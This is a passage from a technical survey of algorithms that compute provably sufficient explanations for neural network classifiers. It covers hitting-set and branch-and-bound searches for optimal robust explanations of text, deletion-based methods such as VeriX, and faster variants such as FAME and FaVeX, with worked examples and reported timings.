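The verifier's task of proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is which words to fix, and the responses are the changes to the free words. Most researchers believe the hardest problems in this class are harder than NP-complete ones. Bassan, Huang and Katz report similar hardness results for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees.

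Slow verifiers are only part of the difficulty. Checking a set is easy for a decision tree, but finding the smallest set is still NP-complete. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that the same is true of a neural network if each free feature has only one possible replacement value, in which case checking a set takes a single run of the network.

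Bassan, Eliav and Gur also extend the Σ₂ᵖ result to ReLU networks with continuous inputs and bounded changes, which is the setting of OREs. Finding an explanation at most n^(1/2 − δ) times as long as the shortest is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard, where n is the number of features and δ is any small positive number. With 10,000 features, that factor approaches 100 as δ approaches zero.

Linear classifiers are easy to handle because their features can be ranked by how much each can lower the margin. If an explanation fixes "film" but leaves "funny" free, swapping the two keeps it robust, because "funny" can lower the margin more than "film" can. A program can therefore fix the words with the largest drops first and stop when the remaining drops add up to less than the margin. In the example, it would stop after fixing "charming" and "funny".

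This shortcut works only when all words have the same cost. With arbitrary costs, the task is to choose the free words with the highest total cost while keeping their total drop below 2.9. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but manageable when the costs are small whole numbers.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ranking for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. The algorithm first measures how far each feature can lower the score. The number of further verifier calls it needs to find a minimum explanation then grows logarithmically with the number of features. No fixed ranking works for an ordinary network, because a word's effect depends on the other words.

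For ordinary networks, a method that relies only on a verifier's answers may need exponentially many calls. For example, to prove that 12 fixed votes are never enough in the majority vote of 25, the method needs a counterexample for each of the 5,200,300 sets of 12. A counterexample must change at least 13 votes, so it can rule out only one set. This limit applies to methods that treat the network as a black box, since a person who knows that the classifier counts votes can see the answer immediately.

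Some texts are easier. For "a charming funny film", one counterexample changes "charming" and "a", and another changes "funny" and "film". A robust explanation must include at least one word from each pair, and the pairs don't overlap, so it needs at least two words.

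## Exact algorithms for text classifiers

The two counterexamples for "a charming funny film" prove that an explanation needs at least two words, but not which two. La Malfa and colleagues give two algorithms for finding an optimal robust explanation. The first extends this reasoning by collecting counterexamples until the lowest-weight set of words that includes at least one changed word from each counterexample is robust. The second finds the highest-weight set of words that can all be free at once, and fixes the rest. Both use the verifier only to check one set of fixed words at a time, so they work with any complete verifier.

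### Collecting counterexamples

Ignatiev and colleagues used the hitting-set algorithm for abductive explanations before La Malfa and colleagues adapted it to text. The algorithm keeps a list of word groups, one for each counterexample so far. Each group contains the words that the counterexample changes. The list starts empty, and every round has three steps:

1. Find the cheapest set of words that includes at least one word from every group on the list.
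2. Call the verifier with those words fixed and all the others free.
3. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, return the set. Otherwise, add the words that its counterexample changes to the list, and begin another round.

The first step is to find the fewest words that include at least one from each of several overlapping groups, which doesn't involve the network. This problem is NP-hard in general but often easy at this size. *On Finding Minimum Satisfying Assignments* (Ignatiev, Previti and Marques-Silva, 2016) solves the same problem with a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies every strict rule and as many optional rules as possible. For a text, the strict rules would be "fix at least one word from this group", and the optional ones "leave this word free".

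On "a charming funny film", where the label stays positive as long as the margin falls by less than 2.9, a run with equal costs might go like this:

| Round | Proposed fixed words | Verifier's answer | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | counterexample, margin falls by up to 4.5 | charming, funny |
| 2 | charming | counterexample, margin falls by up to 3.0 | funny, film |
| 3 | funny | counterexample, margin falls by up to 3.5 | charming, film |
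| 4 | charming, funny | proof, margin falls by at most 1.5 | |

The third proposal still has only one word, because "funny" belongs to both groups on the list. After that, no single word belongs to all three groups, so the next proposal must contain two words, such as "charming" and "funny". If the algorithm had proposed "funny" and "film" instead, the verifier would have found that changing "charming" and "a" flips the label, and the run would have needed a fifth round.

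The first set that passes the check is always optimal. Every robust explanation hits every group of words that can flip the label, including those already on the list. The proposal has the lowest cost of all the sets that hit the listed groups, so no robust explanation can have a lower cost. If the proposal is robust, it is therefore an ORE. In the example, the three groups rule out the empty set and all four single words, although the verifier never checked "film" or "a" alone.

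The algorithm also always terminates. A counterexample leaves the fixed words unchanged, so the new group contains none of them, and the same proposal can't come up twice. The number of rounds may still be enormous. If someone stops the run early, the cost of the latest proposal is a lower bound on the cost of an ORE, but the only robust explanation known by then is the whole text.

To find the other OREs of the same text, La Malfa and colleagues list every combination with the same cost as the first and check each one with the verifier. When all words have equal cost, a five-word ORE in a 25-word text is one of 53,130 combinations with the same cost, so this can take far longer than finding the first ORE. The counterexamples already found can reduce the number of checks, because a combination that misses any group cannot be robust. For "a charming funny film", five other pairs of words remain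 after the fourth round. Only two of them, {"charming", "film"} and {"funny", "film"}, hit all three groups. The verifier would prove the first robust and refute the second, so finding all the OREs takes two extra calls.

### Counterexamples that change few words

The run above was short partly because each counterexample changed only two words. A verifier can return any allowed input with a different label, including one that changes every free word. If it always changes every free word, the first counterexample for "a charming funny film" changes all four words, and any single word hits that group. The algorithm may then have to try each single word and all four pairs that are not robust before it reaches a robust pair, making ten calls in total instead of four.

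A counterexample that changes m of a text's n words rules out the 2^(n − m) sets that fix none of those m words. For a 25-word text, a counterexample that changes two words rules out about 8.4 million of the 33.6 million possible sets, while one that changes 20 words rules out only 32.

La Malfa and colleagues found that the plain algorithm often failed to finish in a reasonable time, especially with large perturbation sets. They therefore added a search for sparse attacks, which are counterexamples that change as few words as possible. They took the idea from work on image recognition and malware detection. When the verifier rejects a proposal, the search picks several random groups of k free words and moves those words' vectors in the directions the network's gradients indicate, without leaving the perturbation sets. If some of these attacks flip the label, the search keeps the most damaging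 one and tries again with k − 1 words. If none do, it makes another random attempt. It stops when k reaches zero or after a fixed number of attempts.

An attack only requires running the network and computing gradients, which usually takes much less computation than a call to the verifier. A batch of attacks can add many groups to the list at once, so the algorithm can skip proposals that the verifier would otherwise reject one by one. The small groups also help the algorithm propose the right words sooner.

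The random search does not weaken the guarantee, because every attack on the list is a real counterexample. If the search misses an attack, the algorithm only takes longer, since the verifier still has to prove the final set robust. If the search finds nothing, the algorithm can add the verifier's own counterexample to the list instead.

The 2016 method of Ignatiev and colleagues finds small groups more systematically, by reducing each counterexample. Suppose the verifier changes all four words of "a charming funny film". With "a" fixed, the other three words can still flip the label, so "a" drops out of the group. With "charming" fixed as well, "funny" and "film" can still lower the margin by 3.0, enough to flip the label, so "charming" drops out too. Neither remaining word can flip the label alone, so the group shrinks to {"funny", "film"}. For a neural network, each of these tests requires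 another call to the verifier, whereas a random attack requires none.

They also tested a version that first frees each variable alone. If changing one word alone can flip a text's label, that word must be in every robust explanation, so it can go on the list as a group of one before the main search begins.

### Freeing as many words as possible

The second algorithm comes from *Minimum Satisfying Assignments for SMT*, by Dillig, Dillig and colleagues, who designed it for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Their formulas came from a tool that helps programmers decide whether an error report points to a real bug, and fewer variables meant simpler questions for the programmer. La Malfa and colleagues apply it to the formula that describes a network and its perturbation sets. Their description and pseudo-code are inconsistent in places, so it is easier to follow the original version and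 treat their additions separately.

The algorithm is a branch-and-bound search, which means that it divides the possibilities into branches and abandons any branch that cannot beat the best result so far. At each point, some words are free, some are fixed, and the rest are undecided. The search also remembers the most expensive free set it has found. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If making every undecided word free would still not beat the best free set, abandon the branch.
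2. Otherwise, choose an undecided word and call the verifier with that word and the branch's free words free, and everything else fixed.
3. If the label cannot change, explore the branch in which the chosen word is free.
4. In either case, explore the branch in which the chosen word is fixed.

When the verifier finds a counterexample in the second step, monotonicity lets the search skip the branch in which the chosen word is free. Once no branches remain, the words outside the best free set are an ORE.

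The same four-word example, with the words in the order "charming", "funny", "film", "a", takes seven calls:

| Call | Free words | Largest total drop | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | charming | 2.5 | proof |
| 2 | charming, funny | 4.5 | counterexample |
| 3 | charming, film | 3.5 | counterexample |
| 4 | charming, a | 3.0 | counterexample |
| 5 | funny | 2.0 | proof |
| 6 | funny, film | 3.0 | counterexample |
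| 7 | funny, a | 2.5 | proof |

After the fourth call, the best free set is "charming" alone, which gives the explanation {"a", "funny", "film"}. This is subset-minimal but one word longer than the shortest explanation. The search then fixes "charming", and the seventh call finds that "a" and "funny" can be free together, which gives {"charming", "film"}. The only branch left fixes both "charming" and "funny". It could free at most two words, which would only tie the best result, so the search ends.

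Branch and bound is more useful than the hitting-set algorithm if a run has to stop early. It usually finds a robust explanation within the first few calls and then improves on it, but it doesn't show how far that explanation is from the optimum. The hitting-set algorithm provides a lower bound, so partial runs of both would show how much the explanation could still improve.

The order in which the algorithm considers the words affects how much of the search tree it can skip. Dillig and colleagues recommend starting with variables that are likely to stay fixed in the optimal solution, because attempts to free them tend to fail and each failure removes a branch. La Malfa and colleagues start with the highest-cost words. This can raise the best total quickly, but it may conflict with Dillig and colleagues' recommendation, since an optimal explanation tends to leave high-cost words free. If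 all words have the same cost, sorting by cost makes no difference.

A good starting value for the best total would also help. La Malfa and colleagues start at zero, but they could start with the total for the free words of a subset-minimal explanation, which is much easier to find. Dillig and colleagues tried the equivalent on their formulas, but the subset-minimal solutions were on average 30.6% worse than the optimum and were a bad guide to which variables to try first. An approximation based on the structure of each formula came within 7.7% of the optimum and worked much better. It isn't clear how well it would work for neural networks.

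La Malfa and colleagues' main addition is a step called shrink. Each time the search frees a word, shrink tests every undecided word once and sets aside those that cannot also be free. These words cannot become free further down the branch, so the search doesn't need to test them again in each sub-branch. Shrink also tightens the bound on how many words a branch can free. Suppose the best free set so far for a 25-word text has 12 words. The search frees a word and finds that 13 of the other 24 cannot join it. Only 11 undecided words remain, so the branch can reach at most 12 free words, and the search can abandon it immediately. Without shrink, the bound would be 25 free words, so the search would have to continue.

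Both algorithms can also force particular words into the explanation or keep them out. To force a word in, the hitting-set algorithm can add it to the list as a group of one, and branch and bound can remove it from the undecided words. To keep a word out, branch and bound starts with that word free. If freeing only the excluded words can change the label, no robust explanation can leave them all out.

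The explanation is guaranteed to be optimal only if the verifier returns a definite result on every check. If the verifier times out on a set, a program can treat that set as not robust and continue. The final explanation will still be robust, because the verifier has proved it, but the set that timed out might also have been robust, with a lower objective value.

### How long the searches took

La Malfa and colleagues report times for five short texts on which the sparse attacks made a difference. Each run used a single processor thread, with a limit of two hours. The times are in seconds:

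| Text | Epsilon | Plain hitting sets | Hitting sets with attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.7 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115.0 | 10.5 | 0.44 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | timeout | 79.2 | 0.79 |
| "so your entire day was spent doing chores ay??!!" | 0.1 | timeout | 1,520.8 | 0.44 |
| "I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak" | 0.05 | timeout | 159.1 | 930.8 |

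The attacks made the hitting-set algorithm about ten times faster on the first two texts and let it finish on three others where it had exceeded the limit. These texts were chosen to show the attacks' benefit, so the typical improvement may be smaller.

Neither of the two better methods is always faster. Hitting sets with attacks were between five and six times faster than branch and bound on "insanely hilarious!" and on the tweet about tweets. But on the tweet about chores, they took 25 minutes, while branch and bound took less than half a second. The length of the text is a poor guide to which algorithm will be faster.

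A second comparison covers three sizes of epsilon-ball:

| | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 0.05 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation length (words) | 5 ± 5 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 7.5 ± 2.5 |
| Hitting sets (s) | 63.70 ± 63.69 | 339.96 ± 334.66 | 3,563.4 ± 3,535.84 |
| Branch and bound (s) | 8.08 ± 7.9 | 176.22 ± 175.92 | 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 |

Branch and bound looks faster at every setting, but we can learn very little from these figures about how long either method takes on an ordinary text. The number after each plus-or-minus sign is almost as large as the time before it, and La Malfa and colleagues do not say what it measures. If it is a standard deviation, the times vary so much that a few slow runs could account for most of the average.

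Each entry more likely gives the midpoint of a range and half its width. The lengths would then run from 0 to 10 words at the smallest epsilon, from 1 to 10 at the middle one and from 5 to 10 at the largest. These are all whole numbers, and the maximum of 10 matches the input length of some of the networks. The times for hitting sets would run from 28 to 7,099 seconds at the largest epsilon, just inside the two-hour limit. At the smallest epsilon, the shortest time would be 0.01 seconds, which makes sense for a text whose empty explanation is robust, since the algorithm then needs only one call.

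If this reading is correct, each time in the table depends only on the fastest and slowest runs and is not an average. The 2,540 seconds for branch and bound would mean that one text took about 0.6 seconds and another about 85 minutes, so a single difficult text could reverse the comparison. Under either reading, the table shows that larger perturbation sets can make both searches hundreds or thousands of seconds slower.

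For certain values of epsilon, La Malfa and colleagues could not extract an explanation from a network with 50 input words within the time limit, which was another reason they preferred k-nearest-neighbour boxes. With boxes around 25 neighbours, they found OREs for some film reviews on a network with 100 input words, the largest they could handle.

### When each algorithm is faster

Branch and bound has its clearest advantage over the hitting-set algorithm when the explanation must include almost every word. Suppose a text has ten words and changing any one of them can flip the label. Branch and bound tries to free each word, fails ten times and returns the whole text. If the verifier's counterexamples always change every free word, the plain hitting-set algorithm goes through all 1,024 possible sets before reaching the same answer. Sparse attacks can remove most of this difference, because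 ten attacks that each change one word force all ten words into the next proposal.

This may have happened with the tweet about chores. Its search ended in 0.44 seconds, so it can't have explored many branches. Long explanations could be the reason, but the timings alone can't confirm it.

The hitting-set algorithm tends to do better when a long text has a short explanation. Suppose that changing "charming" in a 25-word text can flip the label, but no change to the other 24 words can. If the first counterexample changes only "charming", the hitting-set algorithm proposes that word next and finishes after two calls. Even if every counterexample changes all the free words, it needs at most 26. Branch and bound without shrink needs 25 calls because it has to free the other words one at a time. Shrink would add 276 calls without setting aside any words.

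The experiments on formulas fit this picture reasonably well. Dillig and colleagues found that branch and bound was slowest when the optimal solution fixed about 60% of the variables, averaging 28.2 seconds in the basic version and 2.7 seconds with all their improvements. The bound pruned many branches when the solution fixed few variables, and failed attempts to free a variable pruned many when it fixed most of them. Neither worked as well in between. The basic version became impractical at about 18 variables, and many reviews have more words than that.

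Ignatiev and colleagues compared branch and bound with hitting sets on the same family of formulas in 2016. The original 373 problems were too easy to be informative, so they made them harder by attaching an impossible condition as an alternative. One version stated, in effect, that several pigeons can each have a hole to themselves when there is one hole too few. A formula that says "either the original condition holds or the impossible one does" has the same solutions as the original, but a solver must deal with many irrelevant variables. With an hour per problem, the numbers solved were:

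| Pigeonhole condition | Hitting sets | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|
| smallest | 373 | 373 |
| middle | 373 | 195 |
| largest | 371 | 9 |

Branch and bound has to free the irrelevant variables, whereas the hitting-set algorithm never needs to fix a variable that hasn't appeared in a counterexample. The programs also used different underlying solvers, which may account for part of the gap. Word classifiers differ from these formulas because almost every word, including padding, can affect the score.

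The running time also depends on the difficulty of the calls, which varies greatly. The hitting-set algorithm starts with every word free, which is the largest possible region to verify but often contains counterexamples that are easy to find. Branch and bound starts with one free word, where proofs are usually quick, and works towards larger regions. For both algorithms, the slowest calls are probably those near the boundary, where the label only just holds or only just changes. A text with many sets of fixed words near that boundary will be slow with either algorithm.

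The length of an explanation and the number of such sets are hard to predict. Since each search runs on a single thread, a simple solution is to run both at once and stop when either finishes. By the reported times, this would have explained each of the five texts in less than three minutes.

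## Faster methods and larger networks

Both exact algorithms look for the smallest explanation, and the number of sets they may have to check can double with each extra word. They already struggled with reviews of 50 to 100 words. Most later research deals with images, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, observe that most methods for neural networks therefore look for a subset-minimal explanation instead, which loses its guarantee if any one of its features is left free. The usual way to find one is the deletion method.

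### Deleting one feature at a time

The deletion method described earlier frees one feature at a time and fixes it again if the verifier finds a counterexample. Its result depends on the order in which it tries the features.

The table shows each call for "a charming funny film" in two orders. The numbers are the largest total drops in the margin, which must stay below 2.9:

| Call | Starting with "charming" | Starting with "a" |
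|---|---|---|
| 1 | free "charming" (2.5) | free "a" (0.5) |
| 2 | fix "funny" (4.5) | fix "charming" (3.0) |
| 3 | fix "film" (3.5) | free "funny" (2.5) |
| 4 | fix "a" (3.0) | fix "film" (3.5) |
| Explanation | funny, film, a | charming, film |

Each run takes four calls to the verifier, one per word. On the same text, branch and bound took seven, and the hitting-set algorithm took between four and ten. A 100-word review needs 100 calls and a digit image needs 784. The later calls also tend to be slower, because more features vary at once.

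Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, applied this method to image classifiers. Their explanation of a handwritten "2" includes some of the dark background as well as the white strokes, since white pixels in those places could make the digit a 0 or a 3. Each fixed pixel also comes with a counterexample, at no extra cost, that shows how changing it together with the free pixels alters the label. (Wu and colleagues call their explanations "optimal", but they mean subset-minimal.)

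The order in which VeriX tries to free pixels affects the length of the explanation, so it first estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel and then tries them from least to most sensitive. For a linear classifier with equal costs, this order always gives a shortest explanation, but for other networks it is only a good heuristic.

The order can greatly affect the size of the explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan and colleagues) reports an average of 231 pixels for a digit classifier when the program goes through the pixels by position, and 153 when it goes by sensitivity. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) compares several ways of ranking pixels. For a small traffic-sign classifier, explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's ranking and 357 with the ranking from its successor, VeriX+. VeriX+ lets one pixel vary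 at a time and calculates how low the score for the current label could fall. De Palma and colleagues instead calculate how low the margin over the closest rival label could fall, because the verifier has to prove that this margin stays above zero. This reduced the average only slightly, to 352.

### Checking several features at once

The deletion method uses one call per feature even when most features don't matter. VeriX+ (Wu et al., 2024) tries to free half of the features in one call. If the verifier proves that the label holds, they all stay free. If not, the program splits that half and tries again, down to single features if necessary, before it turns to the other half. If an image has 1,024 pixels and only the last one in the order has to stay fixed, the search needs 20 calls instead of 1,024 and returns the same explanation as one-by-one deletion in the same order.

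The verifier has to check the whole group together, because features that can each be freed individually may still flip the label when freed together. But if several features can each flip the label when added to the current free set, the program can fix them all at once, because freeing more features never removes a counterexample.

De Palma and colleagues ran one-by-one deletion and the group search with the same verifier on a digit classifier with 20 ReLU units. Deletion took 183 seconds per image and the group search took 65 seconds. Explanations averaged 71 pixels with both methods.

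### How far from the smallest

Neither procedure shows how much shorter an explanation could be. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) run a second search alongside deletion, first for single features that can flip the label and then for pairs that can flip it together. An explanation must contain every such single feature and at least one feature from each pair, which gives a lower bound on its size.

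For "a charming funny film", the four pairs listed earlier show that every explanation must contain at least two words. If deletion returns {"a", "funny", "film"}, this explanation is therefore at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest. If it returns {"charming", "film"}, no explanation is shorter.

The second search needs many calls, since a text of 25 words has 300 pairs and a digit image has 306,936. Each call is fairly easy, though, because at most two features vary. The results also speed up deletion, which can skip any feature that can flip the label by itself. Bassan and Katz report that their approach often ran 40% faster than existing tools on classifiers of digits and clothing. They also tried grouping related features into "bundles" that each count as one feature, which leaves fewer features to check and can make the explanation easier to read.

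The lower bound is useful only if changing one or two inputs can flip the label. For the majority vote of 25 described earlier, the search would find no single vote or pair of votes that flips the label, so it would return a lower bound of zero, although the smallest explanation has 13 votes.

### Explaining a simplified network first

The methods so far reduce the number of calls or make better use of them. Bassan and colleagues make each call faster by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge units that behave similarly over the region being checked and widen the output ranges to cover the resulting error. These ranges always contain the original network's outputs, so a set of fixed features that guarantees the label for the small network also guarantees it for the original.

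Their toy network with three inputs, described earlier, shows how this works. With the second and third inputs fixed at 1, the original score ranges were 15–22 for class 1 and 46–55 for class 2. A simplified version of the merging step, which combines all three hidden units, widens these ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. They still don't overlap, so the two inputs are enough to guarantee class 2. With only the third input fixed, the merged network gives 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap, so the check fails. Separating one of the three hidden units from the merged group narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which proves that the third input alone is enough.

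The full algorithm starts with a network 10% of the original size. When a check fails, it tries the counterexample on the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise the counterexample comes from the merging, and the algorithm makes the network 10 percentage points larger and repeats the check.

Bassan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs. The dimensions they list imply about 400,000 weights for the digit classifier and 600,000 for the traffic-sign classifier. They ran deletion with and without the simplified networks, and also measured how many pixels each version still had fixed at a time limit:

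| Images | Time without merging | Time with merging | Time limit | Pixels without merging | Pixels with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| Photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

These are clear gains, but nearly three hours for one traffic sign is still slow. The perturbations were also small, at most 0.01 per pixel for the digits and signs and 0.001 for the photographs.

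With enough time, the method returns the same explanation as deletion on the full network in the same order, so the explanation is subset-minimal but not necessarily the smallest. If the method stops early, the features still fixed guarantee the label, but some may be unnecessary. The proof of subset-minimality assumes that the verifier can settle every check on the full network. This is possible in principle for ReLU networks, but the digit and traffic-sign classifiers use sigmoids, which are smooth curves that the verifier has to approximate. Some of their explanations may therefore include a few unnecessary pixels even when the algorithm finishes.

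Two other methods speed up the checks for explanations whose free features can take any value in their range. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first try simple range arithmetic, which is very fast. They call an exact solver only if this fails, and use the computed ranges to simplify the solver's problem. The explanations remain subset-minimal because a feature stays fixed only after the exact solver shows that freeing it could change the prediction. The method reduced the time by up to 89%, with the largest gains on the larger networks.

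Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, divide the range of an input feature into slices and simplify the network separately for each one. The label must hold in every slice, so the explanations are again subset-minimal. The method took over 40% less time for deeper networks on some datasets, but on small networks the extra work of handling several slices often cancelled out the time saved.

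### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, the verifier often reaches its time limit without a proof or a counterexample. The deletion method then keeps the feature being tested fixed, so the explanation still guarantees the label but may contain many unnecessary features.

This problem was severe when De Palma and colleagues computed explanations for a seven-layer image classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters. Other researchers had trained the classifier to resist small perturbations. With 60 seconds per check, the explanations for digits contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples, so it did not show that any of these pixels was necessary.

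They therefore propose sorting the features into three groups. A feature is invariant if it can vary without changing the label, counterfactual if the verifier finds a counterexample, and unknown if the verifier runs out of time. The explanation contains the counterfactual and unknown features. The main change from ordinary deletion is that the unknown features also vary in all later checks. This enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find, so fewer checks time out.

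They illustrate this with a small medical classifier that takes nine features. Ordinary deletion frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and runs out of time on feature 7. It then proves that feature 8 can be free and runs out of time on feature 9, which leaves an explanation of features 6, 7 and 9. The new method marks feature 7 as unknown and lets it vary in the later checks, where the verifier finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The explanation is then features 6, 7, 8 and 9, and only 7 is unknown.

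De Palma and colleagues consider the second explanation more informative, because it separates the features known to affect the label from the doubtful one. However, it doesn't need to include feature 8. The first run had already proved that feature 8 can vary along with features 1 to 5 if the other three stay fixed. The counterexample for feature 8 depends on also changing feature 7, which the explanation keeps fixed. De Palma and colleagues call these explanations "verifier-optimal", meaning that the verifier cannot prove the set of free features with any one feature added. Their own example doesn't meet this definition. The method therefore gives up subset-minimality, even relative to what the verifier can prove, in return for speed and more counterexamples.

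The three-group method is considerably faster than ordinary deletion. The table compares them using the same accelerated algorithm. The three-layer network has about 25,000 ReLU units and 218,000 parameters.

| Network and images | Method | Pixels in explanation | With a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, digits | ordinary | 248 | 0 | 2,690 s |
| | three groups | 255 | 160 | 613 s |
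| Three layers, photographs | ordinary | 461 | 0 | 8,984 s |
| | three groups | 462 | 210 | 1,151 s |
| Seven layers, digits | ordinary | 452 | 0 | 14,318 s |
| | three groups | 457 | 207 | 4,447 s |
| Seven layers, photographs | ordinary | 731 | 0 | 25,487 s |
| | three groups | 733 | 467 | 6,533 s |

The averages cover only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one. The explanations are also very long. A guarantee that needs more than half of a digit's pixels is hard to use as an explanation, although the smaller group of pixels with counterexamples may be easier to interpret.

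FaVeX starts with a group search like VeriX+'s, but gives each group check only a tenth of the usual time. On a traffic-sign classifier with 100 ReLU units, the plain group search took 477 seconds per image. Consecutive checks differ by only a few features, so FaVeX starts each one from the previous check's case splits, which cut the time to 275 seconds. It also starts searching for counterexamples where the last search came closest to changing the label, and varies only the newly freed features, which cut the time to 55 seconds. Finally, once a check on a single feature fails, FaVeX switches to checking one feature at a time, since long runs of unnecessary features are then unlikely. This reduced the total time to 30 seconds.

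Some of these gains did not carry over to the seven-layer network. Reusing case splits made little difference there, and the plain group search was slower than one-by-one deletion (9,165 seconds against 7,980 for digits). When most features have to stay fixed, nearly every group fails, so the time spent checking groups is mostly wasted. FaVeX took 4,447 seconds for digits, but for photographs it was only 5% faster than one-by-one deletion.

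### Discarding many features with one set of bounds

All these methods order features by importance, which is what the explanation is supposed to determine. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this circularity by freeing many features together using a single calculation.

FAME uses linear bounds to add up the effects of the free features, much as one can add up the drops in a linear classifier's margin. For each rival label i, it computes a formula that holds throughout the region:

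(score of i) − (score of the current label) ≤ bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ over the free features j.

Here cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can contribute in favour of label i. If bᵢ is negative, the free features can contribute a total of up to −bᵢ in favour of label i without changing the prediction to i. The current label is guaranteed as long as their contributions stay within this limit for every rival label.

Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features and two rival labels:

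| Feature | Contribution to rival 1 (budget 10) | Contribution to rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| second | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| third | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME first frees the third feature, which has the smallest share. It can then free the first, since the totals are 5 and 11. Freeing the second would raise rival 1's total to 12, so the second stays fixed. With one rival, this procedure always frees as many features as the bounds allow. With several rivals, finding the largest set is NP-hard, but the procedure came within about nine pixels of the best answer on average and was roughly ten times faster.

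These bounds are loose when every feature can vary, so FAME computes them for a smaller region in which at most m features can change at once, and then frees no more than m features. It tries different values of m and keeps the largest set it can free. It then recomputes the bounds with these features free and repeats the process until it finds nothing more to free. For a small convolutional digit classifier, this repetition reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122. Finally, FAME tests the remaining features individually or in small groups, so the order of these tests still affects the result somewhat.

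FAME's explanation always guarantees the label, because the bounds never understate how much the network's output can change. But they may overstate it, so FAME can leave a feature fixed that could safely vary. Without a complete verifier, FAME can't guarantee that the explanation is subset-minimal. No other single feature can be freed using these bounds, but an exact verifier might free more.

To measure how far an explanation is from a subset-minimal one, FAME first tries to flip the label by attacking each fixed feature together with the free ones. If an attack succeeds, the feature has to stay in the explanation. The other fixed features are candidates for removal, and their number is an upper limit on how many could be unnecessary. FAME then runs VeriX+ with an exact verifier on the candidates.

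Suppose the bounds for "a charming funny film" are so loose that FAME frees only "a". An attack that changes "a" and "charming" flips the label, so "charming" has to stay. Changing "a" and just one of "funny" or "film" can't flip the label, so at most two of the kept words are unnecessary. The exact verifier frees "funny" but then has to keep "film", so the real distance from a minimal explanation is one word.

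The experiments show the same difference between the upper limit and the real distance:

| Classifier | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | Candidates for removal | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225.1, 8.8 s | 44.2 | 224.4, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122.1, 5.6 s | 104.1 | 113.5, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7, 5.3 s | 11.9 | 332.7, 9.3 s |
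| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4, 7.4 s | 219.6 | 322.4, 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the candidate counts of 44.2 and 104.1 for the two digit classifiers as the average distance to minimality. The exact verifier removed fewer than nine pixels on average in every case, and almost none for the traffic signs, so FAME's explanations were much closer to subset-minimal than one would expect from the candidate counts.

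FAME was much faster than VeriX+, and its explanations were smaller on average for three of the four classifiers. They can be smaller because VeriX+ finds a subset-minimal explanation, which isn't necessarily the smallest one. For the fully connected traffic-sign classifier, FAME kept about 19 more pixels than VeriX+. FAME's reported average for this classifier also rises from 243 pixels after one round to 333 after repeated rounds. Further rounds can only free more features, so the 243 and 333 averages may cover different images.

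According to the listed architectures, these four networks have only 20 ReLU units each. The more demanding test was ResNet-2B, a photograph classifier with over 100,000 weights and two residual blocks (groups of layers whose input is added back to their output). VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory on it. One round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. Boumazouza and colleagues also report an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure. This is hard to reconcile with 476, since the last step can't fix freed pixels again. The explanations contain about half or three quarters of the image, depending on which figure is right. Without an exact verifier, it is impossible to tell how many of those pixels are unnecessary.

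### Networks that allow smaller explanations

Another approach is to design the classifier so that finding the smallest explanation is manageable. Refaeli and colleagues study networks whose score is a sum of components that each process only a few features. Such a network could treat "not dreadful" as positive if one component processes both words. They prove that finding the smallest explanation is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard in general, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per component.

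They get around this by requiring a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if different components use different values for the same free feature. In their example, two components share a free feature that is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the components contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so the label stays the same. But if the first component uses 0 and the second uses 1, the total is −4, so the stronger guarantee fails.

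One can then calculate the worst case for each component separately and add up the results, as with a linear classifier. A solver can use these sums to find the smallest set that meets the stronger condition. This set always guarantees the label, but a smaller one might be enough under the ordinary definition. Across nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues still obtained much smaller explanations than the deletion method did. If few components overlap, their method can also find the smallest explanation under the ordinary definition.

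### Text classifiers and transformers

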